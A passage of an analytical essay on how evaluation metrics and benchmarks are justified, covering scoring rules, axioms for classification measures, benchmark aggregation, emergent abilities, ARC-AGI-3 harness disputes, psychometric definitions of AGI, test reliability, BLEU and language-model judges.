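The Brier score is also proportional to the average regret of users with different thresholds. If the model gives an ill patient a probability s of being ill, every user whose threshold c is above s stays silent and incurs a regret of 1 − c. Averaged evenly over all values of c from 0 to 1, the regret is (1 − s)²/2, which is half the Brier score. The average is also half the Brier score for healthy people. *Log loss*, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It averages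 regret in a similar way but puts more weight on users for whom one kind of error is much worse than the other.

An even average over all possible costs may not suit any user, though. If the clinic's detector outputs the true frequencies, 1 in 6 for the 48 people it flags and 1 in 476 for the rest, its Brier score is 0.0087. A model that gives everyone a probability of 1% scores 0.0099, which looks nearly as good, but acting on it would cost the clinic 990 instead of 240. Medical statisticians led by Assel similarly objected in 2017 that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%, which is sensible but requires someone to decide which range is plausible.

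### Starting from axioms

Instead of asking about costs, one can list the properties that a good formula should have and check which formulas have them. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, do this for formulas that compare predicted labels with true ones. Four of their properties matter most here:

- **Monotonicity:** correcting an error always raises the score.
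- **Symmetry:** swapping the predicted and true labels leaves the score unchanged.
- **Distance:** the score can be converted into a distance, so that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
- **Constant baseline:** random guesses get the same average score however many positives they contain.

| Formula | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Distance | Constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
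| Accuracy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| F1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | no | no | yes |
| Matthews coefficient | yes | yes | no | yes |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative ones. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true labels. The table covers yes/no predictions only, and no row has a yes in every column. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no formula could have one in every column, because monotonicity, distance and a constant baseline cannot all hold at once.

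For the proof, take n items, more than two, of which exactly one is positive. Let T be the score for perfect labels, a the score for marking one wrong item, b the score for marking the right item plus a wrong one, and e the score for marking two wrong items.

1. A random single mark is right with probability 1/n, and a random pair includes the right item with probability 2/n. A constant baseline makes the two average scores equal, so T + (n − 1)a = 2b + (n − 2)e.
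2. Now take two labelings that each mark one item, but not the same one, and a third that marks both items. If the score behaves like a distance, a detour through the third labeling can't be shorter than the direct route. So T − a ≤ 2(T − b), which means 2b ≤ T + a.
3. Putting the two together gives a ≤ e. Marking two wrong items scores at least as well as marking one, which breaks monotonicity.

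Accuracy does not have a constant baseline. If n is 10, marking one item at random gives an average accuracy of 82%, while marking two gives only 74%, so a system that knows nothing can do better by guessing fewer positives, and best by always answering "no".

The conflict matters less if no one needs all three properties. Gösgens and colleagues want the measure to be a distance when the labels only approximate the truth, because a prediction close to the labels should then also be fairly close to the truth. A clinic whose labels come from a reliable laboratory test doesn't need that property and can use the Matthews coefficient.

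The clinic also has to give up symmetry, the requirement that a score stay the same when predicted and true labels are swapped. The swap turns misses into false alarms and vice versa. The detector would then have 40 misses and 2 false alarms, and its cost would rise from 240 to 4,002, so a formula that reflects the clinic's costs cannot be symmetric. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues similarly that the problem and the aims determine which properties a measure should have. According to the paper, axioms usefully shift the discussion from measures to properties, but the full axiomatic approach probably isn't needed for that.

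A formula chosen for the axioms it satisfies still determines how much each kind of error counts. On the clinic's data, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms do, because there are 99 healthy people for every patient. That happens to be close to the clinic's own ratio of 100. If 20 people had the disease instead of 10, the formula's ratio would drop to 49, although missing a patient would be just as bad as before.

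The choice of formula can reverse a ranking in practice. Gösgens and colleagues took a rain forecasting model from the Russian technology company Yandex and turned its probabilities into yes/no forecasts at six thresholds. Accuracy and balanced accuracy gave different rankings in 96.5% of the comparisons between these versions. The two formulas give identical scores on ImageNet because all its classes are the same size.

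### When groups differ

A similar conflict arises when a score has to be fair to two groups of people. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that a score can satisfy both calibration within each group and *balance* only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of positives. Balance requires the two groups to have the same average score among people who turn out positive, and also among people who turn out negative.

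Suppose a score takes only two values, 90% and 10%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people are positive, so calibration requires 500 high scores, 450 of which go to people who are positive. In group B, 300 people are positive, so it requires 250 high scores, 225 of which go to people who are positive. If officials act on the high scores, they miss 50 of the 500 positives in group A (10%) but 75 of the 300 in group B (25%). False alarms affect 10% of the negatives in group A and under 4% in group B. These differences arise even though nobody has treated the groups differently on purpose, and better arithmetic would not remove them. Alexandra Chouldechova found the corresponding conflict for yes/no predictions. Whoever evaluates such a system has to decide whether it matters more that a score means the same thing in both groups or that both groups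 suffer errors equally often.

### Combining many results into one ranking

A benchmark with many tasks needs another formula to merge the results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish *cardinal* benchmarks, which average the scores, from *ordinal* ones, which use only the order of the models on each task. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, so that they can apply Arrow's theorem, a result from 1950 about voting. No ordinal benchmark that accepts every possible combination of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

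- No single task dictates the result.
- If every task puts model A above model B, so does the benchmark.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem with nine tasks and three models, to which they then add a fourth model, D.

| Number of tasks | Order, best first | Order with D added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
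| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A common rule counts how often each model beats another. Before D is added, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. D loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six, so B now leads A by 19 to 16. (The paper mistakenly prints 17 for A, but the order is the same.) A and B are no longer tied, although every task still ranks A, B and C as it did before. Head-to-head voting also fails to rank these three models, because the results form a cycle: A beats B by six tasks to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four.

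Arrow's theorem does not cover averages, so Zhang and Hardt studied those by experiment. They measured a benchmark's *diversity*, how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models, and its *sensitivity*, how far the final ranking can shift after changes that should not matter. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models without altering their expected order. Diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 or 0.77 depending on how they measured the shift. The largest shift was a third of the table's length on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, and 86% on the much more diverse OpenLLM leaderboard.

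These are worst cases, since an algorithm searched for the most disruptive pattern of noise and could randomize nearly all of a task's labels. Even when it had to keep at least half of the labels, one OpenLLM model's rank shifted by 45% of the table. A benchmark that covers many abilities gives a broader picture, but its overall ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each task, and few developers justify their weights.

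Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Arrow*. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every conceivable set of rankings, but the rankings real metrics produce follow patterns. If the models can be lined up, say from smallest to largest, so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are in either direction from a single best point, then head-to-head voting between the metrics never produces a circular ranking. They looked for this pattern in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and it held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. When they searched for failures, they found circular rankings in 51 of the 57 subjects and reversals caused by adding a model in 44.

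A consistent ranking can still be unreasonable. In formal logic, GPT-4 answered 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 only 40%. GPT-3.5 still wins the head-to-head vote by two metrics to one, because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were slightly shorter. Giving speed, length and accuracy one vote each is a judgement that they matter equally, and probably not many users would agree with it.

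### How a formula can create a finding

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, the model completes the task 35% of the time. If that chance rises to 99%, the model completes the task 90% of the time. The improvement looks much larger when measured by completed tasks than by correct steps, which rise from an average of 9 to 9.9.

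This arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried safety researchers, because dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric often produces the apparent jump in ability. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability p, its chance of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is roughly p to the power L.

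They tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Under exact match, the ability to give four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will usually score zero on a test of 100. The larger test showed that the small models had been doing better than chance all along.

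Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong grade for multiple-choice questions, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large benchmark. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because it depends partly on how many tasks used those metrics. The rescoring, however, covered only two kinds of sum and four sizes of model. Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be illusions.

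Later work has found jumps in performance that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test starts to improve sharply once a model's training error falls below a certain point, whether performance is measured by accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer or the Brier score. But it plots performance against training error instead of model size, so it does not directly contradict the smooth curves of Schaeffer and colleagues.

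*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, their exact-match results fall into two clusters, and so do their results on a continuous score, the error on the model's worst token. This is good evidence against a pure threshold effect, although a worst-token score is still far from an average over all tokens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's language, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as signs of a real reorganisation. However, these measures do not show how well the model performs a task.

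So the metric explains some of the jumps but probably not all. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think that performance curves can't show whether an ability is emergent, since an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would look for a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, and say that researchers have yet to do this for most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a check of the mechanism and changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of data.

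All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable for some purposes. SWE-bench tasks have an average of 121 tests each. If the tests were independent, raising the pass rate on each test from 99% to 99.9% would raise the share of resolved tasks from 30% to 89%. The real effect is smaller because tests of the same code tend to fail together. A programmer who needs working code has good reason to care about the share of resolved tasks, while a forecaster who wants to know what the next model will do is better off with the pass rate on each test.

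### Where the costs come from

Deriving a formula from principles shifts the argument from the formula to the axioms and the harm assigned to each kind of error, which also need justification. This is still progress, because people can argue more sensibly about the harm of a missed illness than about the merits of F1. They may not need to agree on a number. The clinic's detector beats "always no" whenever a miss is more than five times as harmful as a false alarm, so a doctor who puts the ratio at 20 and one who puts it at 500 should both choose the detector.

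Agreement is harder when the same error affects people differently. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these errors differently, so any single ratio between them will be wrong for some patients. The makers of a public leaderboard have a harder problem because they don't know what decisions readers will make with the scores, let alone how bad a mistake would be for them.

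## Can a theory of the ability being tested justify the test?

A clinic that screens for a disease knows what its system has to do and only needs a formula for scoring it. People who want to test intelligence or reasoning must first decide what the ability is. With a good enough theory of that ability, they could work out what to test and how to score the answers.

The most ambitious theory of this kind fits on one line. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took well-known definitions of human intelligence, extracted their essential features and turned them into a formula for any machine. Roughly, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments:

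Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

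The weights keep the infinite sum finite. They also express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Nobody can compute this score. To find K(μ), a tester would have to check every shorter program, and some of those programs never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. The score could still serve as an ideal for practical tests to approximate, for example by sampling short programs, but the tester would then have to choose a programming language.

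The second problem is that the length of a program depends on the choice of *reference machine*, the computer whose language it uses. Switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be as large as you like, and the score uses length in an exponent. Suppose a maze takes 5 bits and a card game takes 12 on one machine, and these lengths are reversed on another. Agent A always wins in the maze and never at cards, while agent B does the opposite. Counting only these two environments, and with no change to either agent, A scores 128 times as much as B on the first machine, while B leads by the same factor on the second.

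*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who accepts the razor for choosing between hypotheses still needs another reason to give simple environments most of the weight in a test. For example, an engineer who needs help with a power station cares more about how a system performs in that one complicated environment than in a thousand simple ones.

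### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's formula counts rewards regardless of how the agent came to earn them. If its makers had built in solutions to many simple environments, the agent would still get full credit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed to control for this. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation he later co-founded, explains that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two students with the same background reach the same level in chess, one after 10 hours and the other after 1,000, the first shows more intelligence by this definition.

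Chollet's formal version also uses program length, so nobody can compute it exactly either. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), is designed to hold priors and experience fixed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people generally share, such as basic geometry and the idea of an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help.

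This control eventually stopped working. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes that leading models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it. Chollet's definition gives a reason to object to such training, because the models would have gained their skill from extensive experience.

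ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. To keep the games distinct, the designers asked whether one program that solved two of them could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, they considered the games probably too similar. This is a crude but practical use of the program lengths in Legg and Hutter's formula.

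The score for each level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among testers who finished the level. (The formula as printed allows a maximum of 132%, but the text gives 115%.) Later levels count more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the model completed.

Chollet's definition supports counting actions, since each action gives the player more experience of the game, but it does not support squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions. ARC Prize squares it to separate near-human play more clearly from inefficient play, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% instead of 50%. A total score of 62.7% could come from a model that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matches the baseline on levels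 making up 62.7% of the total weight and fails the rest. Without the square, the first model would score 79% and the second would still score 62.7%.

The score also leaves out two large inputs. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The score also doesn't count the experience a model gained in training, which Chollet's definition requires testers to take into account. The definition therefore supports the score only if the games are truly new to the model, and outsiders can't fully check that. It is even unclear whether the private games are harder than the public ones, as the 2026 paper claims, because ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public ones are harder.

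### Two scores for one model

The best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for OpenAI's new model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

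| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for its settings two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them.

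ARC Prize originally ruled out special harnesses on its official leaderboard because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. In one game, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet told OpenAI that custom-made harnesses were not allowed, but that general settings available to all of a provider's customers were fair if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results as answers to different questions. It uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, should be able to solve the games with that harness.

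Chollet's definition supports using the 99.9% figure, at least for a claim about how efficiently the whole system learns. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again, so some of its extra actions may result from forgetting that the harness caused. Human testers kept their memories between moves. General memory features add no knowledge of the games, so they do not give the model an unfair prior. Someone who objects that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence is making an additional claim about what AGI requires.

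Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with those of models tested on the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and lists its 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about the different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Both of Astra's scores also depend on whether the games were new to it. OpenAI says its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this does not cover Astra's training data.

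### A definition built on human psychology

Another approach is to test a machine on each of the human abilities listed in a psychological theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom.

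Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
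| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A list like this makes gaps hard to overlook. Few popular benchmarks would have revealed that GPT-5 could not remember a person it had met the day before. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights do not come from CHC theory. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory storage, so they recommend reporting the full profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that give more weight to weak abilities. One common example is the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 0%.

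A deeper objection is that CHC theory describes differences between people. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards usually has a good working memory for other things too, so a short digit test is informative. But a few lines of code can reverse a list of any length and do nothing else. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychologists calibrate such tests on a particular human population, and that the tests may not be valid outside it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that the usual methods for validating a test require meaningful differences between individuals, and that it is unclear whether a language model counts as one individual or as a population.

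The evidence so far gives little support for applying the structure of human abilities to AI systems. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), matched common AI benchmarks to CHC abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac expected several separate factors but found only two, a general one and a mixture of reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Their study did not fully test the theory, because AI researchers had no standard benchmarks for some of its abilities, such as memory span and processing speed.

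Hendrycks and colleagues can answer part of the objection. If AGI means matching a person, then a list of human abilities is a sensible place to look for gaps, even if those abilities are unrelated in machines. They also specify tasks instead of relying on fixed datasets, and do not treat success on their examples as proof that a system has mastered a task. But any practical test covers only a sample of an ability, and the evidence from humans does not show that the same sample is informative for a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that validating the tests on humans cannot answer.

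### Reasoning in a web of expectations

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, agrees that a theory developed for humans may not fit models but would still start with one. He builds on a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A *nomological network* is an explicit set of expected relations among abilities and test results, and each ability is defined by its place in the network. Freiesleben prefers this to Borsboom's causal account because researchers have found internal mechanisms only for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not for reasoning in general. He also thinks that Kane's approach gives too little help with defining a complex ability.

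He illustrates the procedure with reasoning:

1. **State the network.** In CHC theory, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing sequences, solving logical syllogisms and planning. Researchers expect reasoning to rise with working memory and to be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. **Build a benchmark for each task.** A sequence item might show 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and ask for the next number, with 21 as the only correct answer. The items must represent the task, and the scores should agree with those from other benchmarks of the same task. If people want to use the scores to predict something else, researchers must check that they do.
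3. **Combine the tasks and check the relations.** The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Across many models, it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** If the results do not match the expectations, researchers must revise the benchmarks, the network or both.

Some studies suggest that models reason well but have poor working memory. The memory test may be bad, the reasoning test may reward memorised answers, or models may need less working memory to reason than people do. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them carefully.

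The expected independence from emotional intelligence could be even harder to confirm. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Scores on an emotional intelligence test would probably follow the same pattern. Researchers could then blame the test or drop the expectation of independence. If they are always free to do either, they can make almost any benchmark fit the theory. They therefore need to say in advance which results would make them give up a claim.

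### Who supplies the theory?

Freiesleben starts with human psychology because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. This is a good reason to test whether the human meaning applies to the model, but it does not show that the meaning applies. He also suggests learning some of the relations from data. That avoids choosing a theory of human abilities, but if the data come from the benchmarks being examined, the benchmarks' agreement with the resulting network is not independent evidence that they are valid.

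When researchers disagree about the theory, they can validate different tests under the same name. Freiesleben accepts that people with different networks are working with different conceptions of reasoning. A benchmark's makers can then claim only that it measures reasoning as they define it. Most readers want more than that from a score, but they can at least see which definition to dispute. For example, Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a near-maximum score on a test based on Chollet's definition. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, success at such games would mainly be evidence about on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points out of 100.

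ARC Prize did state one expectation before the launch, which was that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, even on games that both could solve. But with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has reached human parity on this measure but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world. It had warned at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent this limit to explain away Astra's result. But it describes the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". Unless ARC Prize says in advance what result would show that the gap has closed, it can answer every high score with a new benchmark.

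## Does a metric that gives consistent results deserve trust?

People who disagree about what reasoning is can still agree that a test of it should give similar results when repeated. They can also compare its scores with human judgements or other tests. They can do these checks without a finished theory of reasoning, so evidence of consistency is easier to collect than evidence that a test measures the right thing.

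### Repeating the test

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly, a score of 80%. If the items are an independent sample from a larger pool, another sample would probably give a slightly different score. The *standard error* estimates how far a score like this typically lies from the model's score on the whole pool:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 items.

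Now suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 500 items. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. But we can do better by comparing the models item by item. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the gap. Suppose the better model alone solves b = 30 items and the other alone solves c = 15:

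SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 0.45)/500 ≈ 0.013

The gap is now more than twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. If the models had instead disagreed on 125 items, 70 one way and 55 the other, the gap would still be 3 points but the standard error would be 2.2 points. Readers of a leaderboard that lists only total scores can't tell these cases apart.

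A small standard error can also mislead when a test is nearly saturated. A score of 95% on 500 items has a standard error of about 1 point, so it looks more precise than a score of 80%. But if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, the curve is almost flat near the top, and one point there represents a large difference in ability. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% on the hardest tier places an AI system on a general capability index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it only to within 4. The post warns against relying on the exact curves, which come from very simple assumptions.

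### Changing the setup

The standard error covers chance in the choice of items, but evaluators also differ in how they run a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, as its main example. Four popular software packages each use a different prompt for this simple test. Their default *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranges from 0 to 1.

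These choices mattered little. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and Epoch saw similar variation without changing the setup. Epoch also found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with its independent runs, so developers seem rarely to overstate their results on this benchmark.

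The harness matters much more on tasks where a model uses tools. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and the result of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%. For open models, the company that hosts the model can matter as much. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests. One host never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. It normally avoids doing so when publishing scores, so its published figures should be less affected.

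Repeating a test may not reveal such faults. A host that cuts off long answers today will probably cut them off tomorrow, and the two scores will agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found an extreme case in bAbI, a test of simple questions about short texts. The prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a route with two steps, such as "west north", so a model that obeyed the prompt got them wrong. Of the 53 models they tested, 47 scored zero on all 52 questions. This result was very consistent, but it had little to do with whether the models could find routes.

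### BLEU and human ratings of translations

Another reason to trust a metric is that it agrees with people. The best-known example is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed in 2002 because human ratings of machine translations were slow and expensive. BLEU compares a translation with one or more human translations of the same text:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

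Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also appear in the human version, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. B is a penalty for translations that are too short.

Suppose the human version is "the committee approved the plan on Friday". The machine output "the committee approved the plan on Monday" matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of 0.81. The output "on Friday the panel backed the proposal" matches four words and one pair but no triple, so it scores 0, even though it keeps the meaning and the first output gets the day wrong. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over many sentences at once, which makes such extreme results less likely.

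Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU against people's ratings of three machine systems and two human translators, rather than claim that matching words is the same as translating well. BLEU's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges. That was a reasonable argument for using BLEU on systems like these, but the five translators differed so much in quality that they were easy to rank.

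The correlation did not hold everywhere. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn described an official Arabic–English evaluation in which the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. They also found that BLEU underrated a system built on hand-written rules compared with systems that learned from translated text. In 2020 Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed that a few very bad systems could produce a high correlation between a metric and human ratings, which could collapse without those systems. By then researchers mostly wanted to compare good systems with each other, and the original evidence helped little with that.

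### Language models as judges

Developers now often have a language model grade open-ended answers, and they usually justify this in the same way, by its agreement with people. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose people approve 90 of 100 answers and a judge model approves all 100. They agree 90% of the time, but the judge has not told good answers from bad ones. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, like the κ in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, but does not assume that random answers would be spread evenly over the options:

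κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is again the observed agreement, and C is the agreement we would expect if both raters assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate. In this example, P and C are both 0.9, so κ is 0. If people and the judge each approved half the answers and agreed on 90%, C would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.8.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports results from a preprint by Gurram that compared automatic graders with two human annotators:

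| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Text matching and a human | 0.05 |
| Three language models combined and a human | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini and a human | 0.57 |
| The two humans | 0.84 |

The best automatic judge agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other. Combining three models did not help, perhaps because some were weaker or because they made the same mistakes. This result comes from one preprint whose best judge was a small, older model, so it doesn't settle how well the judges of late 2026 perform. But it shows why developers should measure how well their judge agrees with people on their task, rather than assume that it agrees.

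Caban examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters, such as kappa. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share, 47%, is not an estimate for the whole field. The 26 include SWE-bench, which grades programs by running tests. Reporting kappa would not have fixed the flaws that OpenAI found in those tests.

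A judge model can also give consistent verdicts that differ from people's. Caban cites work by Wei and colleagues (not the team that studied emergent abilities) in which judge models repeated their own verdicts 91% to 98% of the time but mostly matched human verdicts less than 70% of the time. Caban's own survey suggests a possible reason. He and three language models coded the same 55 papers. They agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (0.83 on a scale like kappa's), which is printed in the paper, but much less on whether that statistic suited the study (0.54), which takes judgement. In 8% to 10% of cases, the models also supported their answers with quotations that were not in the paper.

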